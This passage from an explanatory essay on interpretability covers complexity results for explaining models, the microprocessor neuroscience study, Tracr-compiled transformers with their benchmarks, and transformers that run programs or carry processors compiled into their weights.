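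A weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, turned out to be more promising. It rewrites programs so that, when two of them have the same length and compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one a rewritten version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do this on the basis of well-studied cryptographic assumptions. If one program were neatly organised and the other disorganised, a reader of the obfuscated code could run it on any input but could not feasibly work out which of the two it came from. Such methods are far too slow for ordinary use. They show that code can be this uninformative, but not that training a network produces code like it.

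### The cost of an explanation

Even when a computer could answer a question, the search may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model by how long such searches take. Each model accepts or rejects an input made up of yes-or-no features. A decision diagram checks one feature at a time and branches on the answer. Its branches can merge again, and no path checks the same feature twice, so ordinary decision trees are a special case. A linear classifier is a single unit like the AND gate. The neural networks have several layers of units.

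| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required: can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer features settle the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason: does this particular set of features settle the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
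| Count completions: with some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists generally treat as manageable. They believe the other classes have no polynomial-time method. For an NP-complete problem, it is easy to check evidence for a "yes", such as a changed input that reverses the decision, but finding that evidence may require an enormous search. For a coNP-complete problem, the easily checked evidence is for a "no". A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem puts one search inside another, since one must find a set of features and show that no values of the other features change the decision. A #P-complete problem requires counting all the solutions.

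The networks are never easier than the other two models, but whether decision diagrams are easier than linear classifiers depends on the question. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is harder for decision diagrams. Suppose a linear classifier has weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, accepts any total above 5, and has accepted an input with all four features present. The feature with weight 4 is not enough alone, but the two heaviest features guarantee a total of at least 6. Ranking features by importance works for any linear classifier. A decision tree has no such ranking, because a feature that matters on one branch may be irrelevant on another, and the problem is NP-complete even for trees. Counting completions is easier for diagrams, because one can add up the accepted inputs from the bottom. For a linear classifier, an exact count is hard, although a good approximation is not.

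The results for networks also matter for compiled systems. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is hard by translating logical formulas into weights, one gate at a time. An AND gate with n inputs becomes a unit that adds its inputs, subtracts n − 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The hard cases in this proof are therefore compiled networks, whose builder knows what every unit is for.

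These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues do not present them as a definition of what people find interpretable. The computation required also depends on the size of each model, and for some tasks a decision diagram must be exponentially larger than an equivalent network. The questions concern single decisions, though *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall logic.

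### Are these cases too unusual to matter?

An engineer could object that such trouble is rare in practice, because busy beaver researchers look for extreme machines and complexity theorists study worst cases, while people write ordinary software so that they can predict what it will do. This is largely right. Even among the five-state machines, which nobody designed to be predictable, simulation and general deciders settled all but 13 of 181 million. Engineers also avoid code that is hard to analyse. For example, coding standards for safety-critical software commonly require every loop to have a fixed upper limit. Trained networks differ from both the extreme cases and ordinary software, because people neither pick them for being hard to analyse nor write them to be predictable.

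But clear, deliberately written code can have the same problem. BusyBeaverWiki gives a version of Antihydra in eight lines of Python, excluding comments. A programmer could read it in a minute, but it is no easier to tell whether it halts. Brubaker notes that the most notable five- and six-state machines all have fairly simple descriptions of this kind, although some researchers had expected the longest-running ones to be hopelessly complicated.

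Programs written by people can also be hard to understand. In 2003 the programmer Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines unsettled. It had about 6,000 lines and no comments, and other researchers who tried to review it gave up. But the later collaboration simplified and improved one of its techniques, and used it to settle more than 99.8% of the machines that did not fall into simple loops.

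## A microprocessor and Tracr: testing interpretation methods on systems whose design is known

Researchers who interpret a trained network usually have no known design to check their findings against, so they can't confirm that a pattern reflects how the network works. They can test the method on a system that people designed and compare the result with the design. Researchers have done this with an old computer chip and, more recently, with transformers compiled from short programs.

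### Brain research on a video-game chip

The MOS 6502, launched in 1975, was the processor in the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's home video games. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how the 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram is accurate enough to run the original games.

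Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the simulated chip like a laboratory animal. Its behaviours were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, because the simulator was too slow and the hardware for the game controls had not yet been reconstructed. They could record every transistor without error and disable any of them individually, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a human brain.

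Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Computer science undergraduates learn this hierarchy. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard analyses of brain data would lead a researcher towards this explanation.

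Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. The equivalent here was to jam one transistor at a time in its "on" state and check whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference.

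No part of the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, so it would be wrong to call any of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong used a certain instruction while starting up. Every transistor needed for that instruction alone would then seem specific to Donkey Kong, but a fourth game that used the same instruction would need it too. The lesion results are accurate for the three games, but they don't support predictions about others.

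Other analyses produced patterns that looked like brain data and had little to do with the design. Neuroscientists often plot how strongly a neuron responds to some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a response, and plotted these responses against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed to respond most at particular brightness levels. Yet none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. When the researchers averaged the activity in small regions of the chip, they got rhythms that were much like those in brain recordings but were by-products of the computation.

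Some results were partly right. *Granger causality* is a statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. The test correctly found that the chip's registers, its small internal stores, affect the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

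The most successful analysis summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns. Two of them tracked the two phases of the chip's clock, and another tracked the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, all of which are real features of the design. However, Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew. A researcher with an unfamiliar chip would have no such list, and would still have to work out what the chip does during each clock cycle.

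Even the full wiring diagram did not reveal the hierarchy. An algorithm that sorted part of the chip's transistors by their connections found several "types", some of which corresponded to real roles, such as storing a value from one clock tick to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it carries out an instruction. The diagram was enough to build the simulator, though, and anyone can use the simulator to predict what the chip will do next without knowing what an adder is. A person can therefore pass the test of reconstruction, and much of the test of prediction, while knowing almost nothing about why the chip has its parts.

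### Were the methods at fault, or the games?

Jonas and Kording argued that neuroscientists would fail to understand a chip with their current approaches, not that experiments can't explain one, and they suggested several improvements. A video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, but if the chip had run a program that repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions would have revealed the transistors needed for that operation. Better theories would also have helped, since someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them.

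The study divided neuroscientists. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas described a workshop where some people said they had had the same idea years earlier and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", noting that brains rewire themselves as they learn, have no separate software, and have spare circuits that take over when others fail. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, and thought it unclear whether current methods would ever show how the brain computes.

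Sejnowski's points are good reasons not to draw firm conclusions about brains from a chip. But several of the differences between them should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of component, responds identically every time and does not repair itself. A method that finds misleading patterns under these conditions needs some other justification before anyone relies on it in a harder case. Learned networks are one such case, because later components can partly compensate for one that a researcher disables.

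Some of the failures turned out to be the fault of the methods. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, studied the same chip and games again. They disturbed transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a transformer to infer these influences from recordings made without disturbances. They used one half of the chip's transistors for training and the other half for testing.

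Influences between transistors are rare, with about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of recording. Wang and Kording therefore used a score that is 1 if a method ranks all the true influences above everything else and close to 0 if it ranks pairs at random. On Donkey Kong, the trained method averaged 0.48, while Granger causality scored 0.13. Without further training, the trained method scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

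This is a large improvement, but the method had to learn from a system in which researchers could already establish the causes by experiment. It also maps influences without explaining what they are for, and the map changes while the chip runs. Transistor 452, for example, affected hardly any others at one moment and a large number at a later one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that large language models pose the same problem on a far greater scale, because a complete wiring diagram shows which parts can influence each other, but researchers lack a theory for working out function from structure. That argument would be easier to assess with a transformer whose function someone knew in advance.

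### A programming language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language for describing such functions. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so a programmer can write only steps that a transformer could carry out.

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. An *element-wise* operation changes each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, *select* and *aggregate*, work together to move information between positions, as an attention head does. *Select* compares every position with every other and makes a yes-or-no table of which positions each one gets information from. *Aggregate* then averages some value over the selected positions.

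The following program calculates, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is element-wise and gives each letter a 1 if it is "x" and a 0 if it isn't. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all the earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions. For the string "xacxx", the results are:

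| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

At position 4, for example, the average of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1 is 3/5.

Unlike a program in an ordinary language, a RASP program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP's select operation can compare only two positions at a time, because attention works on pairs. These limits make it possible to calculate from a program how many layers and attention heads are enough for its task.

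Weiss and colleagues trained transformers, rather than writing the weights by hand, and compared them with the RASP programs. One task was to count, for each token, how many different tokens appear equally often in the input. They trained a two-layer transformer both to answer correctly and to attend to the positions that the RASP program selects. It reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns close to the program's. Occasionally a transformer trained on a task learned the RASP solution on its own. This shows at least that transformers can learn programs of this kind, although Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model this way.

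### From three lines of code to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built the missing compiler, Tracr, which turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer without any training. Their main example is the program above, compiled for strings made from the letters a, b, c and x.

Tracr first converts the program into a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend on it. It then works out which values each variable can take. There are finitely many, since the alphabet and the maximum length are fixed. With three positions, for example, the final fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

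Next, Tracr reserves separate directions for each variable in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position. In the example, the list has 14 numbers. Six are flags for the token (the four letters, a marker for the start of the text and a padding symbol), and five are flags for the position. Exactly one flag in each group is 1 and the rest are 0. Another number is always 1, for use as a constant. The last two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

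Tracr translates each operation separately. The element-wise step becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. If the flag for "x" is 1, the MLP adds 1 to the number reserved for is_x. Select becomes the weights that compute attention scores, and aggregate becomes the weights that determine what an attention head copies and where it puts the result. The compiler then places each block in a layer after the blocks it depends on and assembles the weight matrices.

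The attention step takes a little arithmetic, because RASP's selections are all or nothing and attention works with proportions. Tracr gives each selected position a score of 100 and each unselected position a score of 0. The start marker gets 50, which makes it a fallback when the program selects nothing. A transformer converts a score s into a proportion by calculating eˢ and dividing by the total for all positions. At the letter c in "xacx", the selected letters are x, a and c, so each of them gets

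e¹⁰⁰ / (3e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + e⁰),

which differs from 1/3 by less than one part in 10²¹. The values of is_x at these letters are 1, 0 and 0, so the attention head writes 1/3 into the number for frac_prevs.

Lindner and colleagues trace the whole calculation for the start marker followed by "xacx", the first four letters of the string in the table above:

| After this layer | is_x at x, a, c, x | frac_prevs at x, a, c, x |
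|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. They exist because this kind of transformer always alternates attention and MLPs, starting with attention, but the program needs an MLP first. Someone who knew the program but not this convention could not explain why the idle layers are there.

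In other respects, a person with the program and the compiler's labels can do nearly everything that the five tests of understanding require. They can use the program to predict the output for any string the model accepts. They can make the network count the letter "a" instead by changing an entry in the lookup table of MLP 1. There are only 256 four-letter strings over this alphabet, so a computer can check all of them and guarantee the result. Anyone with Tracr can also rebuild the network from the three lines of code.

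Much of this ease comes from the compiler storing each variable separately. If we replaced the two numbers for is_x and frac_prevs with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and adjusted every layer to match, the network would give the same answers by the same steps. But at the last letter of "xacx", the stored numbers would be about 1.06 and 0.35 instead of 1 and 0.5, and neither would stand for anything in the program. A similar rotation of all 14 numbers would mix every variable with the others. Lindner and colleagues mention rotation as a simple way to obscure a compiled model and acknowledge that their tidy layout is unrealistic.

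### Squeezing the program into fewer dimensions

Tracr also wastes space by reserving room for every variable in every layer, even layers that don't use it. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to make the network work with a shorter list of numbers, which would push it towards superposition.

They left the compiled layers as they were and trained a single matrix W, with 14 rows and d columns, to translate between the old list and the new one. When a layer writes a vector v, the network stores the shorter vector vW. When a later layer reads it, the network expands it to vWWᵀ. When d is less than 14, WWᵀ cannot leave every vector unchanged, so compression can lose information. Training adjusted W to reduce both the error in the final answer and the difference between the original and compressed networks' outputs at each layer.

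The compressed network needed only six dimensions to do the task essentially as well as the original, and it did worse with fewer. With eight dimensions, is_x, frac_prevs and the flag for "x" mostly kept their own dimensions. The flags for a, b and c disappeared, because the program never needs to tell these letters apart. The position flags overlapped, an arrangement called superposition.

The directions for these flags can overlap because only one flag is ever on at a given position. Three such flags could share two dimensions as arrows 120 degrees apart. If the first flag is on, reading along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0.75 correctly picks out the first flag. If two flags were on at once, their readings would both fall to 0.5, below the threshold, and both flags would be wrongly read as off.

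The flag for "x" also overlapped somewhat with is_x, which holds nearly the same information at a different stage of the calculation. Lindner and colleagues could identify all this only because they knew what each of the original 14 numbers meant. Someone given just the six-dimensional network would face much the same problem as with a small trained network, even though its layers came from the same three lines of code.

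Another program, which sorts a list of different numbers, showed that compression can change the method as well as the layout. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger. This count gives the number's place in the sorted order, and the program moves it there. In the list 3, 5, 4, 2, all four numbers are no larger than 5, so 5 goes in fourth place. The compiled network stores the place as a set of flags, one for each possible place.

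After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed around 0.8 because the compressed network had begun to store the place as a single number along one direction. This happened even though its training had penalised departures from the original's intermediate steps. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the source program was still behaviourally faithful to the network but no longer explanatorily faithful, and it was no longer a reliable reference for checking interpretations of the network.

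### Scoring methods against an answer key

Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at any familiar shape. Tracr was meant to provide networks whose workings are already known, and other researchers soon used some of them to test a program that finds circuits automatically. One obstacle was that few people can write RASP, the language Tracr compiles.

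Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 programs and their compiled weights. Most of the programs are short, but the largest network has 2.7 million parameters. They first asked language models to write the programs in RASP. The most successful, GPT-4-turbo, wrote 57 of the 101 in the test set correctly, compared with 96% when it could use Python, so people had to write many of them. Thurnherr and Scheurer also tested each compiled network on 1,000 examples, because Tracr does not translate every program correctly. TracrBench gives scores only for the language models that tried to write RASP, and leaves it to others to score interpretation methods on the networks.

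InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released the same year, makes the test cases more realistic by training networks to follow known programs instead of using compiled weights directly. During training, a computer takes the value of a variable from the program's run on one input and substitutes it into the program's run on another. It makes the corresponding substitution inside the network and adjusts the weights until the network's answer changes in the same way as the program's. The training also penalizes any effect the rest of the network has on the answer.

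Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used this technique to test a method for telling whether two networks use the same algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the order, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, with different designs and weights, and all were at least 96% accurate.

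The method compares the activations of two networks that use the same program and a third whose program may be different. It measures how often the first two resemble each other more than they resemble the third. The score is 0 if this always happens and 1 if it happens no more often than chance, in which case the third network probably uses the same program.

Networks built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method could therefore distinguish two approaches that give the same answers, which a test of outputs alone could not do. It also gave intermediate scores to programs that differ only in detail.

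Sun and Toneva then applied the method to trained language models completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Similarity scores averaged 0.73 within one family of models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. The check against compiled programs makes this result more credible. But the method shows only whether two networks work alike, so someone still has to find out how one of them works.

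### Are compiled networks too unlike trained ones?

A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting properties that make them unrealistic. For example, a method that inspects one number of the residual stream at a time would recover is_x immediately in the original 14-dimensional network, but might miss it after a rotation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that features and algorithms found in Tracr's networks may not carry over to trained transformers. Lindner and colleagues agree, and regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

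The meaning of a method's failure on a compiled network is less clear. Thurnherr and Scheurer reason that any method that can interpret a trained transformer should also work on a simpler, compiled one, so researchers can use compiled networks to test methods but not to develop them. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, since a method might depend on a property of trained networks that compiled ones lack. For example, a tool for separating features in superposition has nothing to separate in Tracr's original layout. The compressed version would be a fairer test, if compression has not changed the algorithm.

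Some of the differences are limitations of one compiler. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a language and compiler that can handle loops, because the transformer uses the same weights in every layer. For instance, a program can find whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position stays unchanged until the one on its left has finished, then combines that result with its own bit and becomes finished too. For the input 1, 0, 1, the first position starts finished with the value 1. The second gets 1 after one pass through the layer, and the third gets 0 after another, which indicates an even number of ones.

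ALTA also doesn't need a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values, as Tracr does. Such a table would need 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, entries to check five-letter words against a dictionary, while ALTA can use one rule for each word in the dictionary. But Shaw and colleagues note that their compiler can produce only a relatively small part of the space of possible weights. Like RASP, it can't represent a network that outputs probabilities, as language models do.

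More fundamentally, a compiled network shows that a transformer can implement an algorithm, but not that it would learn the algorithm in training. Shaw and colleagues sometimes found that a transformer could represent an algorithm but did not learn it from examples. In some of these cases it succeeded once they also trained it on the program's intermediate steps, but in others it still failed.

They prove that this can happen when part of a program could be deleted without changing the answer to any training example. Some weights in the compiled network can then take any value without affecting those answers, so the examples do not determine them. For example, a program may contain a rule that applies only to long strings. Someone who wrote the rule knows what the network will do with a long string, but training on short strings does not favor that rule over a different one. Similarly, the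 AND gate's truth table did not determine its weights.

### Compiling one part and training the rest

Tracr requires a program that specifies everything the network does, so it can't be used for tasks that nobody knows how to program. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) introduced Cajal, a language for programming only part of a network before training. Training depends on how the output would change if a weight changed slightly, and an ordinary program with yes-or-no steps provides no useful information about this. Cajal restricts programs to a form that compiles to linear units, which only weight their inputs and add them up, so training can work through them. In experiments, networks connected to these compiled parts learned faster and from less data, and were easier to debug.

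*Compiling to transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the language to attention. Its programs can contain *free variables*, names they use but do not define. A programmer might write "if c is true, reverse the sequence" and leave the network to learn how to compute c. The paper proves that the compiler is correct. It also describes experiments that put a program for conditional reversal into an attention head and, through training, produced a transformer that used it.

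This partly answers the objection about realism. The network around the compiled head gets its weights from ordinary training, but researchers know exactly what the head computes and can check whether an interpretation method finds it. The known design covers only the head, so a method could identify the reversal correctly and still be wrong about how the trained part controls when it is used.

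## A transformer that runs any program: known weights, unknown software

Each network that Tracr compiles can do only the task in its source program. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer from the company Percepta that can run many different programs without changing its weights. The weights implement an *interpreter*, a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions one at a time. The instructions are in WebAssembly, a low-level code format that compilers can produce from languages such as C.

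The transformer is small, with seven layers and 36 numbers at each position. It takes a program as input tokens, runs it, and outputs a record of every step. Tzamos reported a speed of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, with at most five tokens per instruction. In one demonstration, a compiled Sudoku solver finished a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. A summary on daily.dev lists another demonstration, the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to pair up two groups, such as workers and jobs.

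The post was unclear about where the weights came from. It described a model that "learns an interpreter" but also mentioned the compilation machinery that generated its weights. By late March, Percepta had published code for compiling programs directly into transformer weights.

### Finding a value in the record

WebAssembly keeps its working values on a *stack*, a list that instructions add to and remove from at one end only. To calculate 3 + 5, the model goes through these steps:

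| Instruction | Number the model outputs | Change in stack depth | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 3 on the stack | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| Put 5 on the stack | 5 | +1 | 3, 5 |
| Add the top two | 8 | −1 | 8 |

It then outputs 8 as the answer and halts. An ordinary computer would overwrite its memory, but a transformer can only add tokens to the end of its output, so it has to look back through earlier tokens to determine what is on the stack.

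To find the depth of the stack, the model uses an attention head that gives every earlier step the same score, and so averages the changes in depth. After the three steps above, the average of 1, 1 and −1 is 1/3. Multiplying by the number of steps gives a depth of 1.

It is harder to fetch the value at one particular address and ignore all the others. For this, each stored value has a key made of two numbers. The key for address i is (2i, −i²), and a search for address j uses the query (j, 1). Attention multiplies the key and the query number by number and adds the products:

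score = 2ij − i² = j² − (i − j)²

During a search, j stays the same, so the score depends only on how far i is from j. It is highest when i = j. With three addresses, the scores are:

| Address | Key | Searching for 1 | Searching for 2 | Searching for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | **1** | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 0 | **4** | 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | −3 | 3 | **9** |

Ordinary attention would still mix in some of the wrong values. In a search for address 2, it would turn the scores of 3, 4 and 3 into proportions of about 21%, 58% and 21%. Percepta's transformer uses *hard-max* attention instead, which takes only the value with the highest score and averages any ties.

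Ties matter because a program may write to the same address twice and need only the latest value. One solution is to add to the second number of each key a small amount that grows with time but stays below 1. Later writes to an address then score higher than earlier ones. A write to the wrong address still can't get the highest score, because its score starts out at least 1 lower.

### Why two numbers make the search fast

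An ordinary transformer compares each new query with every earlier key, so the work per token grows as the record gets longer. Over a million tokens, a single attention head makes about 500 billion comparisons.

When each key has two numbers, it is a point on a plane, and the query is a direction. The key furthest in that direction scores highest. The address keys lie along a curve, and the score along it rises to a single peak and then falls. A computer can therefore compare the scores of two neighbouring points in the middle and discard the half without the peak. Searching a million addresses this way takes about 20 comparisons.

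With one number per key, the highest score would always belong to the largest or smallest key, so no query could pick out an address in between. Fast searches are also possible with three numbers per key, but Tzamos notes that the method quickly becomes less efficient in higher dimensions.

### Rebuilding the interpreter

Percepta's post came without code or weights, but it was detailed enough for others to build their own versions. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how an AI agent built one in a day and a half for a software architect with no background in machine-learning research. This version has 12 operations and 964 parameters. On every test program, its output matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token. The fast search was 35 times quicker than a full scan of 50,000 entries.

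The agent also tried to train a transformer to do the same job. The trained model learned to fetch the right two numbers from the stack but had trouble adding them, and at best it got 39 of 50 test programs completely right. When the agent went back to setting the weights directly, the interpreter worked immediately.

This is a successful reconstruction from a description, but not everyone involved needed to understand it. According to the account, someone who can direct an AI to build such a system may not know why it works well enough to predict when it will fail.

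A second rebuild, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, handles 19 WebAssembly operations and passes all 50 of its test programs. Its fixed weights don't do all the computation, because a separate analysis of each program first calculates codes for the transformer that specify, for example, where the value of a local variable comes from. None of the 19 operations is a jump, so a program can't go back to an earlier instruction and always stops when it reaches the end. The 964-parameter version does have jumps, so its programs can run for a very long time or forever.

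### What the weights leave open

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a similar machine in enough detail for a reader to learn what each part is for. Its input holds both the program and the memory, an arrangement that *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) compared to a punchcard. Loom carries out one instruction on each pass through its eight layers, then feeds the updated memory back through the same layers.

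| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the current instruction |
| 2 | Reads the values that the instruction uses |
| 3 | Follows any addresses stored in memory |
| 4 | Subtracts one value from another |
| 5 | Writes the result to memory |
| 6 | Works out whether to jump, and which instruction comes next otherwise |
| 7 | Chooses between jumping and going on |
| 8 | Corrects small numerical errors |

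All 22 kinds of instruction in Loom use the subtraction in layer 4, and layer 2 prepares the inputs for it. Turkcan proved the subtraction correct and also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

Someone who has studied all this can say what every weight in Loom is for, but not whether the machine will sort a list, play Snake or solve a Sudoku. That depends on the program, because Loom does all three with the same design and no retraining.

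Turing's 1936 paper already described a machine of this kind, which could imitate any other Turing machine when given its table. If such a machine has unlimited memory, determining which programs make it halt is the halting problem. Loom's memory has a fixed size, so without outside input it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. But it has far too many possible states to check them all.

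A transformer's weights reveal more about a program compiled directly into them than about one run on an interpreter. In the network that Tracr compiled to find the fraction of "x"s, the weights detect the letter. If an interpreter ran the same program, nothing in its weights would be specific to "x" or fractions. Counting the letter "a" instead would require editing the program. Changing the weights that do subtraction would affect every program that uses subtraction.

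The guarantees also differ. One can prove Tracr's network correct by checking every possible input. Tzamos guarantees that Percepta's transformer will execute the Sudoku solver correctly if the solver is correct. AbdelStark's *Transformer VM* builds on Percepta's design and adds a cryptographic proof that a run was computed as claimed. Neither guarantee would reveal a mistake in the solver.

Tzamos also argues that running a program inside the model is more transparent than sending it to an outside tool, because every intermediate step appears in the output. Creel calls this kind of access run transparency, and it could help someone trace an error. But a three-minute run at 30,000 tokens per second produces more than 5 million tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. An ordinary interpreter can also log its steps.

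### Processors inside a language model

Percepta's transformer only runs programs, but *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) adds a compiled processor to Qwen3.5-4B, a trained language model that can also hold a conversation. The processor uses RISC-V, a standard design, and occupies 11 new layers in front of Qwen's original 32, whose weights are unchanged.

The processor's memory uses a feature that Qwen already had. Three-quarters of Qwen's attention layers keep a table of numbers that stays the same size as the conversation grows. Normally, old values in the table fade and new ones blend with them. Agrawal turned off the fading, gave each memory address its own row, and made every write replace the old value completely. For example, if a row holds 2 and the model writes 6 at half strength, the row becomes 4, but at full strength it becomes 6.

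The processor passed the official RISC-V tests and ran 18 million instructions without an error. Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* reports that the processor also ran the game Doom. In a similar project, *nesformer*, dbreunig compiled the NES games console's processor into a Qwen3.5 model. That processor is closely related to the 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording studied.

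On a set of large multiplications, Qwen's accuracy rose from 55% to 97.5% when it could use Agrawal's processor. Since the processor is exact, the remaining errors probably arose when Qwen passed it a problem or reported the answer. Trained weights handle both steps, so knowing the compiled part completely is not enough to predict the combined model's answers.

A compiled processor can also run a neural network. Agrawal's follow-up, QwenPU, runs stories260K, a language model with 260,000 parameters that writes children's stories. A person can read the processor's design and the C program that runs on it, but nobody can readily explain the 260,000 learned numbers that the program uses as data.

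### Compiling a network that came from training

QwenPU is slow because it carries out the story model's arithmetic one instruction at a time. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) estimate that the outer model has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character of a story. They removed the processor and compiled a trained story-writing network directly into the layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so that one token of the outer model produces one character.

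The main difficulty was keeping the arithmetic exact. Qwen stores numbers in a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number from −256 to 256 but not every larger one. For example, 257 has to be rounded to 256 or 258. An ordinary trained network would go outside this range and accumulate errors.

Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained a network whose hidden units can only be on or off and whose weights are small whole numbers. A unit turns on if its total z reaches its threshold θ. Two ordinary units in the outer model can reproduce this exactly. With relu(a) meaning a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, the calculation is:

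output = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

If the threshold is 5, a total of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a total of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a total of 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1. The design limits the gap between the lowest and highest possible totals to 336 in the first layer and 500 in the next two. This keeps every number in the calculation within the exact range, if the compiler uses a mirrored version of the formula for low thresholds.

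The story network outputs the next character from an alphabet of 64, based on the last 16 characters and a memory of which character followed the last time a similar sequence appeared. Its 5.7 million nonzero weights were learned in 73 minutes of training on 50 million characters of simple stories. The compiled version takes up 40 layers in front of Qwen's 24.

In the tests, the compiled network generated the same 300 characters as the network it came from, both on its own and after a conversation. It generated 85 to 90 characters per second when it skipped Qwen's original layers. But it predicted unseen stories less well than stories260K, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 45% and 54% for the correct next character. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the restrictions on the network's arithmetic and its short window contributed,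 but they did not test them separately.

Qwen itself decides when to call the story writer. In a test, it called the story writer for all 30 story requests and for 4 of 30 other messages, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

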